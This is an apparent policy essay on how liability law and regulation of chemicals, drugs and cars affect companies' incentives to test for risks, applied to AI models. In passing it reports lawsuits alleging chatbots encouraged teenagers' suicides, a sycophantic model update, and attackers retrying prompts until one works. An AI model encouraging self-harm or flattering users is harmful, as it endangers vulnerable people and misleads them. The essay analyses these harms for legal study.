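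In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son, Adam, to kill himself and helped him plan it. They say that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into a single week to release the model before a competing Google launch. In its answer, OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and that the model had passed. It also alleged that Adam already had a mental illness.

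The Raines could not win just by proving that OpenAI rushed. If GPT-4o passed the tests OpenAI ran, several more months of similar tests might have produced the same result. The Raines would do better to identify a different test that would have exposed the danger. An obvious candidate is a test of how the model responds to a suicidal teenager over weeks of chats, because OpenAI acknowledged on the day they sued that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Because of the allegation about Adam's mental health, jurors would also have to decide whether a safer model would have saved him.

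A plaintiff can avoid some of this by relying on what the company already knew. In *Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, a father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son Jonathan to kill himself so that the two could "be together". *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports the father's allegation that Jonathan's account was flagged 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but that Google never restricted it. Lior suggests that courts could require AI companies to protect people, much as therapists must when their patients threaten violence. The father would not need to prove what a test would have revealed if Google's own system had already detected the danger. He would still have to show that restricting the account or alerting someone would probably have saved his son.

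State attorneys general have taken another route. On October 14, 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI in their own state courts, following a similar suit by Florida in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also accuse it of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing, and Iowa's suit has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. Iowa also alleges that OpenAI failed to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

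According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. The article describes the suits as following a consumer protection strategy that won $942 million from Meta.

According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. A state can generally win penalties under consumer protection law by proving that a company misled people, without proving that the deception injured anyone in particular. A company that calls its product safe without having tested it may mislead customers whatever the test would have shown. But penalties go to the state, and if the states seek damages for particular users, they will probably have to prove what caused those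 users' injuries. Private plaintiffs certainly will. Bernard and Hendrix report that California's courts have grouped many of the private suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding, where judges may have to decide how far *Jones* applies to a chatbot.

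## Does liability discourage companies from looking for risks?

When a company tests its product, it may produce the evidence an injured person needs to sue it. Without such tests, that person may have nothing to show a jury, as happened to Cinderella Jones when she blamed Ortho's contraceptive pill for her illness. Tort law can therefore reward a company for not looking for risks, even though judges insist that it has a duty to look.

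In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, the law professor Wagner (1997) makes this argument about chemicals. She distinguishes between what scientists cannot find out and what they could find out if somebody paid for the research. Scientists cannot ethically feed people a suspected carcinogen, so some doubt will remain about whether results in mice apply to humans. But one or two laboratory tests can often show whether a chemical deserves concern, and the manufacturer could run them. Courts nevertheless make the plaintiff bear both kinds of uncertainty. Wagner calls the result "immunity for ignorance" and argues that courts also impose a "penalty for knowledge".

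### How a test can hurt the company that runs it

A developer might follow several hundred volunteers for six months to learn whether its model makes people emotionally dependent, and find that it often does. Any user who claimed to have become dependent could then cite the study as proof that the model can have this effect. The study would also establish when the developer learned of the danger. If the developer then carried on as before, a jury might award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish conduct such as knowingly disregarding a danger. Ramakrishnan points out that even if nobody sues, bad results can damage a company's reputation and attract scrutiny.

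A reassuring result is worth much less to the company. Wagner argues that most customers already assume products are safe, so a study that finds no harm wins few sales, and competitors selling the same chemical benefit from it for free. It may not help much in court either. Some states do not accept the state-of-the-art defense, and plaintiffs usually have some choice about where to sue. Where the defense is available, a jury may still decide years later that the testing was slightly inadequate, in which case the company loses the defense and the plaintiff can use any unfavorable results against it.

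The managers who decide whether to test may never face the consequences. Wagner cites the law professor James Henderson, who observed in 1983 that managers who put off a safety problem can expect to have changed jobs by the time the harm appears.

Her argument applies mainly to harms that take years to appear or have many possible causes. When a product injures someone immediately, the victim can often prove the cause without the manufacturer's research. The argument is therefore much stronger for emotional dependence on a model than for the obvious flattery of April 2025.

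### When skipping the test is cheaper

An example with invented figures shows how the incentive works. A developer can spend $5 million on a test for a hazard that has a 5 percent chance of existing. If the hazard exists and nobody fixes it, it will cause $1 billion of harm. The test has an 80 percent chance of detecting the hazard if it exists, and fixing it would cost $50 million.

Without the test, the expected harm is 5 percent of $1 billion, or $50 million. With the test, the expected costs are:

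- $5 million for the test itself;
- $2 million for repairs, because there is a 4 percent chance that the hazard exists and the test detects it;
- $10 million of harm, because there is a 1 percent chance that the hazard exists and the test misses it.

The total is $17 million, so running the test saves $33 million on average. But the developer pays for harm only when victims win in court. If they win 10 percent of the time, because most cannot prove what injured them, the developer expects to pay $5 million without the test. With the test, it expects to pay $8 million: $5 million for the test, $2 million for repairs and $1 million to victims of a hazard the test missed. Skipping the test therefore saves the developer $3 million on average.

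Now suppose that skipping the test raises the victims' chance of winning to 60 percent, perhaps because courts shift the burden of proof to a company that did not investigate. Skipping it would then cost the developer $30 million, so the developer runs the test.

| | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected cost to everyone | $50 million | $17 million |
| Cost to the developer if victims win 10 percent of the time | $5 million | $8 million |
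| Cost to the developer if skipping the test raises that to 60 percent | $30 million | $8 million |

On these figures, the developer will test if skipping the test would give victims more than a 16 percent chance of winning. Courts could therefore encourage testing by improving victims' chances somewhat, even if most victims would still lose.

The example may be optimistic in assuming that a developer that tested and missed the hazard is no worse off in court than one that never tested. If the test produced faint warning signs that the developer misread, its own records could raise the victims' chance of winning from 10 to 60 percent. Testing would then cost the developer $13 million, and would save it money only if victims had more than a 26 percent chance of winning when it skipped the test. Delay also weakens the incentive to test, because a company that discounts future costs at 5 percent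 a year would count a $5 million bill due in twenty years as less than $2 million today.

### Strict liability or negligence?

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) models someone who must decide whether to learn how dangerous an activity is before choosing how much care to take. According to the summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), strict liability leads that person to gather the right amount of information. This is because someone who pays for all the harm and all the precautions has the same costs as society. If victims in the example always won, the developer would compare $50 million with $17 million and run the test.

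Under negligence, the outcome depends on how courts define reasonable care. If they judge a company only by what it actually knew, it may decline to acquire information "no matter how cheaply it can be done", in Shavell's words, quoted by Wagner. Suppose that the test in the example is free and that the developer is liable only if it fails to fix a hazard it knows about. If it tests, it has a 4 percent chance of discovering that it must spend $50 million, which costs it $2 million on average. It pays nothing if it doesn't test, so it is better off turning down even a free test.

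If courts instead ask what the company should have known, the company again has a reason to test. A negligence rule can even encourage too much research. Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued in another 1992 article that a company that takes due care escapes liability altogether, so it may spend more on finding out what due care requires than the information is worth to society.

Wagner objects that Shavell's case for strict liability assumes victims can get evidence about the risk from someone other than the company. Even under strict liability, victims must prove that the product caused their injury. If only one in ten can prove this, the developer again compares $5 million with $8 million. The objection is serious for harms that develop slowly, but it matters less when a chat log records what the model told the victim, or when an expert can later run the missing test on a saved copy of the model.

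Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would help much with AI. A developer proven to have known of a danger would still face punitive damages and probably larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish both, but compensation alone may not deter carelessness enough. Evidence about causation would also become more damaging, because the developer could no longer defend itself by showing that it had taken care.

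Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to trace the attack to a downloaded model than to a hosted one. Because they must prove causation under both negligence and strict liability, either rule gives the developer a reason to publish the weights, which is the riskier choice. Ramakrishnan thinks only negligence also gives the developer a reason not to publish, because a jury can treat the release itself as careless. This overstates the difference between the rules, since he also says that juries under strict liability would punish bad conduct with larger awards.

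His argument about bankruptcy is stronger. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. A basic safety program costs $10 million and leaves a 1 percent risk of the catastrophe, while an advanced program costs $50 million and reduces the risk to 0.5 percent. The advanced program would prevent $1 billion of expected harm for an extra $40 million.

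Yet the developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion. Under strict liability, the basic program has an expected cost of $60 million, including the 1 percent chance of losing everything, and the advanced program has an expected cost of $75 million, so the developer chooses the basic one. Under negligence, if a jury would certainly find the developer liable with the basic program and not liable with the advanced one, the basic program still costs $60 million but the advanced program costs only $50 million, so the developer chooses the advanced one. Real juries are less predictable, which weakens the incentive, but the same reasoning applies to money spent on looking for catastrophic risks.

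Even so, a careful company benefits from a negligence rule only if courts can tell, years later, which tests it should have run. The same difficulty limits comment m.

### Chemicals that nobody tested

The record on industrial chemicals fits the theory but doesn't prove it. In 1984 the National Research Council, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, estimated how much was known about the chemicals Americans used. Wagner reports that the council found no toxicity information for about 80 percent of some 48,500 largely unregulated chemicals and couldn't complete a full health assessment for any of them. Chemicals made in large quantities were no better tested than the rest.

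Drugs and pesticides, which usually needed approval before sale, were tested more often. The Council found no toxicity information for 25 percent of drugs and drug ingredients and 38 percent of pesticides and their ingredients. Makers of all these products could face lawsuits, so the difference suggests that regulation prompted more testing than liability did. The comparison is imperfect, however, because people take drugs deliberately and can more easily connect them with an injury.

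Wagner also studied 43 chemicals about which little was known. There were typically ten to a thousand times as many patents mentioning a chemical as toxicity studies on it. This comparison is crude, because a patent may mention a chemical only in passing, and researchers need only a limited number of studies of each one. Her count of authors is stronger evidence. Researchers at universities and research institutes had written 95 percent of the 195 published studies of effects on people, although companies may have paid for some of them.

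Congress had tried to fix the problem in 1976 with the Toxic Substances Control Act, which declared that manufacturers should be responsible for developing safety data. But before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order tests on a chemical, it had to find that existing data were inadequate and that the chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or would reach people or the environment in substantial amounts. The agency therefore often needed evidence that a chemical was dangerous before it could order tests. By 1989 it had received complete test data for only six chemicals, according to a government audit that Wagner cites.

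The act also gave companies a reason not to test voluntarily. They had to report bad results, which could lead the EPA to demand more tests or restrict sales. A company with nothing to report usually escaped attention. Wagner (2004) found the same flaw in environmental law more generally, and added that companies invest in discrediting public research that suggests their activities are harmful.

Little had changed by the late 1990s. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) reported that for most important chemicals in American commerce, "the simplest safety facts still cannot be found." In 1998, the EPA checked nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. It found a full set of basic toxicity data publicly available for only 7 percent of them, and no basic toxicity data publicly available for 43 percent.

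Congress amended the act in 2016. The EPA can now order the tests it needs to evaluate a chemical without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. It must also decide on the safety of each new chemical before manufacture begins. Congress still did not require a basic set of tests for every chemical.

Companies might have skipped many of these tests even without the threat of lawsuits. A cancer study cost $2 million to $4 million by the mid-1990s and was unlikely to increase sales. The chemicals record is therefore better evidence that liability failed to make companies test than that it stopped them from testing.

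### Meta's research on teenagers

A dispute over Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, offers more direct evidence of how fear of lawsuits can affect research. In 2023, the District of Columbia sued Meta under the District's consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents in which its researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers, then demanded them back, saying they were confidential legal communications. The documents dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health.

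In the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (2025), Judge Yvonne Williams described communications about Meta's research on teenagers. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove the parts of their research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. Another concerned the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. The lawyers' advice included the words "remove", "block" and "limit".

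A company can normally keep legal advice secret, but not if it sought the advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Williams held that this exception applied to Meta. She found only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for belief, and did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong.

Meta rejected the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Even if true, this denial does not address the allegation that lawyers blocked research before it produced any findings.

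Other judges have not settled the matter. In January 2026 a federal judge in California held that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about the company's research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July the District's highest court declined to overturn Williams's ruling, finding no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that had supported Meta's appeal.

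The *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a 2023 guide for company lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". Lawyers have good reasons to tell researchers not to exaggerate or speculate in writing, but the same caution can lead researchers to drop a study. Outsiders will rarely know whether researchers wrote more carefully or dropped one.

Two juries found against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, the state accused Meta of hiding what it knew about dangers to children, and jurors found that the company had broken state consumer protection law, according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (2026). They ordered it to pay $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal, TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* (2026) reported. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and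 awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child, according to the ABA Journal.

A verdict that punishes a company for hiding what it knows gives companies a reason to disclose risks, but also a reason not to look for them, since a company that had never studied its young users would have had less to hide. A negligence verdict is less likely to reward ignorance, because negligence can cover dangers the company should have known about.

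### What encourages companies to look anyway

Evidence of testing can help a company defend itself. Ramakrishnan notes that under a negligence rule, a developer's top lawyer can tell its leaders that good testing offers some protection against ruinous liability. Developers seem to agree, since in the lawsuits he reviewed, each said it had taken reasonable precautions and none argued that its model's dangerous behavior had been impossible to predict or prevent. OpenAI, for example, cited its mental health testing in the *Raine* case.

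The value of such evidence depends on which tests the developer runs. A developer that mainly wants a good record for court has reason to repeat familiar tests that its model will probably pass, and to avoid new ones that might reveal an unfamiliar harm. It could therefore run many tests and learn little about unmeasured risks.

Choosing not to look for risks can also expose a developer to liability. Courts can award punitive damages for reckless indifference, which might include refusing to run a test after staff suspected a serious danger and asked for one. But plaintiffs would need evidence that staff had suspected the danger, which gives the developer another reason to keep such discussions out of writing.

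Customers can punish a company for harms they notice, but seldom for slow ones. Insurers could encourage testing by charging less to companies that do it, but Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can also discourage companies from investigating. A company that does not know whether its product is dangerous can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. If it investigates, it may learn that it faces much higher costs than average. A cautious company may therefore prefer to buy insurance without investigating, even if the information is free.

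This result is less worrying for a large developer that can absorb some risk. Insurers can also raise prices at renewal after bad losses. In earlier work, the same economists found that a company does benefit from learning about the risk when insurers cannot tell whether it has investigated. Insurance may therefore encourage or discourage investigation, depending on what the insurer can observe.

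Professional standards seem to have had little influence in older industries. Wagner cites a 1983 study of nine companies by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who found that engineers' ethical codes did little to make products safer. Work on a product was often so divided that managers could wrongly assume somebody else had tested it. The commitment of senior management mattered most. Outside accounts from the early 1980s praised Monsanto for its attention to safety, yet Wagner notes that the company later objected to two EPA screening tests estimated to cost $200,000 to $328,000 per chemical.

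AI companies may have stronger research cultures than other makers of dangerous products. OpenAI publicly admitted that it had not tested its April 2025 update for sycophancy, and plaintiffs can now quote that admission. But Ramakrishnan warns against assuming that AI companies are much more selfless. Other manufacturers often test partly because they fear regulators, and he thinks a purely self-interested AI developer has had less reason to test because regulators have put less pressure on it.

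## How does drug law make companies look for unknown side effects?

An American company may not sell a new drug until it has given the FDA evidence that the drug is safe and effective. A missing test therefore hurts the company, which cannot start selling. In a lawsuit, a missing test usually hurts the injured person instead, because that person has to prove what caused the injury.

### From the elixir to thalidomide

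Congress built this system in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing the mixture for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company broke the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a name for medicines that contained alcohol.

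The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to send reports of their investigations to the FDA before selling a new drug. The FDA could reject a drug it found unsafe, but an application took effect after 60 days if the agency did nothing, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that when Kelsey, a pharmacologist, joined the FDA, it had seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all these applications.

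Kelsey reviewed an application from the Merrell company to sell thalidomide, a sedative. She asked for "better evidence" because Merrell had not shown that the drug was safe, not necessarily because she thought it was unsafe. While Merrell waited, doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, which affected thousands of babies. The FDA did not approve the drug for sale at the time, but some 20,000 patients in the United States had taken it in what *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls an unregulated clinical trial. The agency identified 17 American cases of the birth defects, according to its *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

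Congress responded in 1962 by moving the burden of proof from the FDA to drug manufacturers. Until then, the Supreme Court explains, the FDA had to prove that a drug was harmful to keep it off the market. The 1962 amendments required the manufacturer to show that its drug worked and was safe under the conditions of use on the proposed label. They also required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold, whereas the agency's silence had previously been enough.

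### Three phases of trials

A company first studies a new drug in the laboratory and in animals, and needs the FDA's authorization before giving it to people. Human trials then usually have three phases, which Groban describes in the *Gilead* opinion.

| Phase | Usual size | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 80 people | Find a tolerable dose and rule out gross toxicity | About 70 percent |
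| II | Up to several hundred patients | See whether the drug seems to work, and find common short-term side effects | About 33 percent |
| III | Several hundred to several thousand patients, over one to four years | Weigh benefits against risks, and find rarer or slower side effects | 25 to 30 percent |

Multiplying the shares suggests that only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase I reach an application for approval. The sequence of phases also limits the harm a drug can do, because few people take it until there is some evidence about its dangers.

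### Why approval cannot settle rare risks

Even several thousand patients are too few to reveal a rare side effect. Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in a fraction p of the people who take it. The chance that none of the n people in a trial has liver failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. p can be as large as about 3/n and still leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no cases, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

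If 3,000 patients take a drug and none develops liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. If 10 million people later took the drug, that rate would mean 10,000 cases. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 patients without a case.

Harm is harder to detect when a drug raises the rate of an already common illness. Suppose 0.5 percent of patients would have a heart attack in a given year without the drug, and 1 percent would with it. In a year-long trial with 1,500 people on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo, there would be about 15 heart attacks in the drug group and seven or eight in the placebo group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten, so the company could easily dismiss it. The trial would also reveal little about people it excluded, or about effects that appear after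 the first year.

### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are also common among people who don't take it. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 after trials in which about 5,000 people took it, and those trials did not show an increase in heart attacks. Merck hoped that Vioxx would damage the stomach less than older painkillers.

Merck designed a trial called VIGOR to test that hope. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller, for a median of nine months. The results, which arrived in March 2000, showed that the Vioxx group had about half as many ulcers, bleeds and similar complications, but more heart attacks. The final count was 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, though the journal article published that November included only 17 of the 20.

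VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group, so either Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck argued that naproxen was preventing them. To explain the whole difference between the two groups, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80 percent of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Merck never ran a trial designed mainly to resolve the question, and the FDA then had no general power to order one. The heart attack findings did not appear on Vioxx's label until April 2002, two years after the results.

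The clearest evidence came from APPROVe, another trial with a different purpose. Merck was testing whether Vioxx stopped growths in the colon, called polyps, from coming back. About 2,600 people took Vioxx or a placebo for up to three years. Forty-six people on Vioxx had a heart attack, a stroke or another problem involving a blood clot, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004. By then, about 20 million Americans had taken it.

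In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 lawsuits, without admitting fault. It had won most of the cases that reached a jury. Heart attacks have many causes, and even a clinical trial that shows a doubled risk cannot identify which patients would not have had one without the drug.

In VIGOR and APPROVe, researchers found a danger that neither trial was mainly designed to measure, because they compared large groups and recorded many kinds of serious illness. A duty to investigate unmeasured risks could rely on the same method. But VIGOR shows that an unexpected result may be ambiguous, and a company with a profitable product has reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the product.

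### What companies must do after approval

Drug companies must keep looking for side effects as long as they sell a drug. The federal regulation *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires them to review reports of harm from any source, including doctors, studies and unpublished papers. If a harm is serious and unexpected, the company must report it to the FDA within 15 calendar days, "whether or not considered drug related". For a harm found in a post-approval study, this deadline applies only if the company sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it.

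"Unexpected" means the harm is not on the current label, or is more severe or more specific than the label describes. The company must also promptly investigate every case it reports this way, and keep a record of what it tried if it cannot learn more. So the regulation creates a duty to investigate, but only after someone has been hurt.

The regulation weakens one of the disincentives that Wagner identified in her work on chemicals, because a company may deny that its report is an admission that the drug caused the harm. An injured patient can still use earlier reports to show that the company had notice of the risk. But the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to keep records and file reports, so it is also risky to avoid collecting reports.

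Reports work best for rare illnesses that start soon after a patient takes the drug. The FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2019), a draft guide for companies, gives the example of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a dangerous skin reaction. A doctor who sees one case will suspect a drug, but may not suspect one when an elderly patient has a heart attack. Many harms go unreported, and the FDA cannot calculate a rate from the reports because they do not show how many people took the drug without trouble.

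The FDA therefore also uses Sentinel, which searches large collections of electronic health records and insurance claims. The organizations that hold the data put it in a standard format so that each can run the same program on its own records. Sentinel can compare people who took a drug with people who did not, without waiting for anyone to report a suspected side effect. But it can miss harms that the records do not capture or that appear after patients have left the database.

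### The power to order a study

Congress gave the FDA stronger powers in 2007, partly because of Vioxx. Since March 2008 the agency has been able to order a company to study an approved drug's safety. The relevant part of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, section 355(o), allows this for three purposes:

- to assess a known serious risk;
- to assess signals of a serious risk;
- to identify an unexpected serious risk when available data indicate "the potential for a serious risk".

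The last purpose comes closest to a duty to investigate an unmeasured risk, although the FDA still needs some data pointing to a possible danger. Those data can come from a chemically related drug, so a company may have to study its product because of what happened to users of a different one. If the drug is already approved, the FDA can require a study only if it has also learned of new safety information, which can include a new analysis of old data.

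This requirement resembles the one that hampered the EPA's testing of chemicals, but the FDA starts with much more information, because every company has already submitted trial results and must keep reporting harms. Even so, the FDA can order a study only if adverse event reports and Sentinel's standard tools will not be enough, and a clinical trial only if a less demanding study will not be enough.

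The 2007 law also let the FDA order changes to a label. A company has 30 days to propose a change or explain why none is necessary. Discussions may last another 30 days, the FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 days to comply. Without extensions or appeals, the process takes about three months, compared with the two years between VIGOR and the new Vioxx label. The FDA can move faster when necessary to protect public health.

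A company that breaks these rules without good cause cannot legally ship the drug. It also faces fines of up to $250,000 per violation, which can grow to $10 million in one proceeding if the violations continue, according to the FDA's 2019 guide. Even $10 million is small beside the $100 million Gilead expected to spend on further trials of its HIV drug. The shipping ban is a much stronger threat, but the FDA may hesitate to use it when patients depend on the drug.

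### How often the studies are late

According to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal year 2024, companies were behind schedule on 489 of the 1,636 required studies that were open on September 30, 2024, or 30 percent. Among the safety studies required under the 2007 power, they were behind on 218 of 885, or 25 percent.

These percentages exaggerate the problem because the FDA generally measures delay against the original timetable, even if it has agreed that the company needs more time. But they also leave out some possible future delays, because the FDA counts a study as on schedule when the work is not yet due to begin, which was true of 334 of the 885 safety studies.

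Older studies better show how long it takes to get answers. Of the 316 studies that the FDA required in fiscal 2018, companies had fulfilled 35 percent by September 2024 and were late with 24 percent. The FDA had released them from another 20 percent, for example because a study was no longer feasible or useful. Most of the rest were still under way, awaiting the FDA's review or not yet due to start.

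Companies eventually finish many studies. When Congress passed the 2007 law, they had 1,636 unfinished studies that they had promised or the FDA had required. Only 34 remained open by late 2024, according to the FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. However, the FDA's main drug center had released companies from 406 of its 1,553 studies in that group, so a study can be closed without anyone having answered its question.

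### *Wyeth v. Levine*

After Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her right forearm, the drug company Wyeth argued that FDA approval had shifted responsibility from the company to the agency. In April 2000, a physician assistant had injected Wyeth's antinausea drug Phenergan into Levine's vein by IV push. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene. Levine could have received it through an intravenous drip, which almost entirely avoids that danger.

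The FDA had approved injectable Phenergan in 1955 and reviewed its label several times since. The label mentioned gangrene and amputation but did not specifically warn against the IV-push method. A Vermont jury found the warning inadequate and awarded Levine $7.4 million, before a deduction for her settlement with the clinic. Wyeth argued that federal law overrode her claim because a jury should not be able to reject a label that the FDA had approved.

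The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Levine in 2009. Justice Stevens wrote that a manufacturer is responsible for its label "at all times". An FDA rule let Wyeth strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards. Wyeth could have defended itself with clear evidence that the FDA would have refused the change, but it had none.

Wyeth also argued that it could change the label only in response to new information. Stevens answered that new information includes new analysis of old data. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations after Phenergan injections, the first of which Wyeth learned about in 1967. As these cases accumulated, Wyeth could have analyzed them and warned doctors. The decision therefore supports a modest duty to investigate that would require a company to study the reports it already has.

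Stevens supported keeping lawsuits alongside FDA approval partly because the agency had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and manufacturers knew more about their own products than the agency did. He thought lawsuits "uncover unknown drug hazards" and encourage companies to disclose them. This is more plausible for drugs than for industrial chemicals, because federal law forces drug companies to collect reports of side effects that a patient's lawyer can later obtain.

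Justice Breyer joined the majority but wrote that lawsuits can also interfere with carefully chosen warnings, and that some people blame them for raising drug prices. He left open the possibility that the FDA could adopt a binding rule making a label both the minimum and the maximum warning. Congress could go further, as it did when it expressly overrode certain state requirements for medical devices. A legislature that required approval for AI models would face the same choice, and should say clearly whether approval protects a developer from lawsuits.

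### What would work for AI models

A drug company proposes particular uses for its drug, so the FDA can judge whether the drug is safe for those uses. A frontier model has no comparable list. A developer could seek approval for coding and office work, but people would still ask the model about their medication and get an answer without going through a doctor. An approval requirement would better suit a few extreme capabilities that are dangerous whatever the developer intends, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A regulator could refuse release until the developer had shown that its safeguards worked, much as the FDA's Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide for lack of evidence.

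AI models also change too quickly for conventional trials. A pill's active ingredient stays the same for decades, whereas OpenAI was updating GPT-4o every few months. A phase III trial of one update could have still been running when the next update replaced it.

A developer could still copy this gradual exposure. It might offer an update to informed volunteers, then to a small random sample of users, and then to everyone, stopping if serious problems appeared. Developers already compare two groups of users in A/B tests, and the Vioxx trials suggest that these tests should record serious harms of every kind, whatever their main purpose. Testing updates this way would raise a question of consent because, unlike patients who agree to join a drug trial, most people in an A/B test do not know they are in one.

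The rule of three is more favorable for AI if simulated conversations resemble real ones, because a developer can run millions of simulations cheaply. Three million without a failure would then imply a failure rate below about 1 in a million. But nobody knows in advance how people will use a new model. The rule also fails for deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random but keeps trying until one works, and can then share it.

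Incident reporting would be easier to adopt. A developer that hosts its model can count conversations, so it could estimate how often a harmful reply occurs, whereas the FDA cannot estimate from its reports how often a side effect occurs. But the developer would know less about what happens to users afterwards. A doctor may learn that a patient on a new drug is in hospital, while a chatbot's developer may see only that a user stopped writing. To find out more, a regulator might need a system like Sentinel that links records of chatbot use to health records, and many users would reasonably object to that.

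A reporting rule would also need a sensible definition of "unexpected". If developers had to quickly report only the harms missing from their own published list of risks, they could reduce the number of these reports by listing every harm they could imagine. Drug companies are less able to do this because the FDA reviews their labels.

The power to order studies would suit AI well, particularly the provision on related products. Evidence that one company's model encouraged delusions could justify ordering tests of another company's model. But a regulator could not give developers six years to finish. Simple tests would need deadlines of weeks, and an order for a longer study should carry over to later versions of the model so that a developer could not escape it by releasing an update.

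## How does car safety law find defects without approving cars before sale?

An American carmaker can sell a new model without federal approval. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the government writes safety standards, each manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet them, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) deals with dangers that emerge later. The system therefore depends heavily on people noticing and reporting dangers on the road.

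### Self-certification and recalls

Federal standards cover brakes, seat belts, crash protection and many other features. A manufacturer does not have to run the exact test a standard describes, but it may not certify a car if reasonable care would have revealed that the car does not meet the standard. This amounts to a duty to investigate, though only for dangers that a standard already covers. NHTSA checks some certifications by buying and testing vehicles on sale to the public, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

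The Act also requires manufacturers to notify NHTSA and owners when they find a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk, even if the car meets every standard. Since 1974, they have also had to offer a free remedy. Congress thus imposed a duty to recall that courts have mostly declined to create in tort law. The duty applies to software as well as mechanical parts.

### From complaint to recall

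Congress strengthened the early part of this process after the treads peeled off Firestone tires on Ford Explorers and other vehicles, in crashes that killed more than 200 people in the United States. Ford had begun replacing the tires in Saudi Arabia in 1999, but no law required it to tell NHTSA.

The TREAD Act of 2000 requires manufacturers to report foreign recalls. Rules issued under the Act also require larger manufacturers to send NHTSA early warning data every quarter. They list claims that blame a vehicle for a death or injury, and count complaints, warranty claims and field reports by the vehicle part involved. NHTSA can then look for patterns that no single claim would reveal. But the Act does not let NHTSA use these rules to demand information that a manufacturer does not possess, so a company that has never studied why its cars stall can report the complaints but not the cause.

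Once a manufacturer determines that a defect affects safety, it has five working days to notify NHTSA. The deadline runs from the company's own decision, so a company can delay notice by delaying that decision. A federal court narrowed this loophole in a 1983 case against General Motors, holding that a manufacturer cannot avoid its obligations by declining to reach a conclusion. To enforce that rule, though, NHTSA may have to show years later when the company should have decided.

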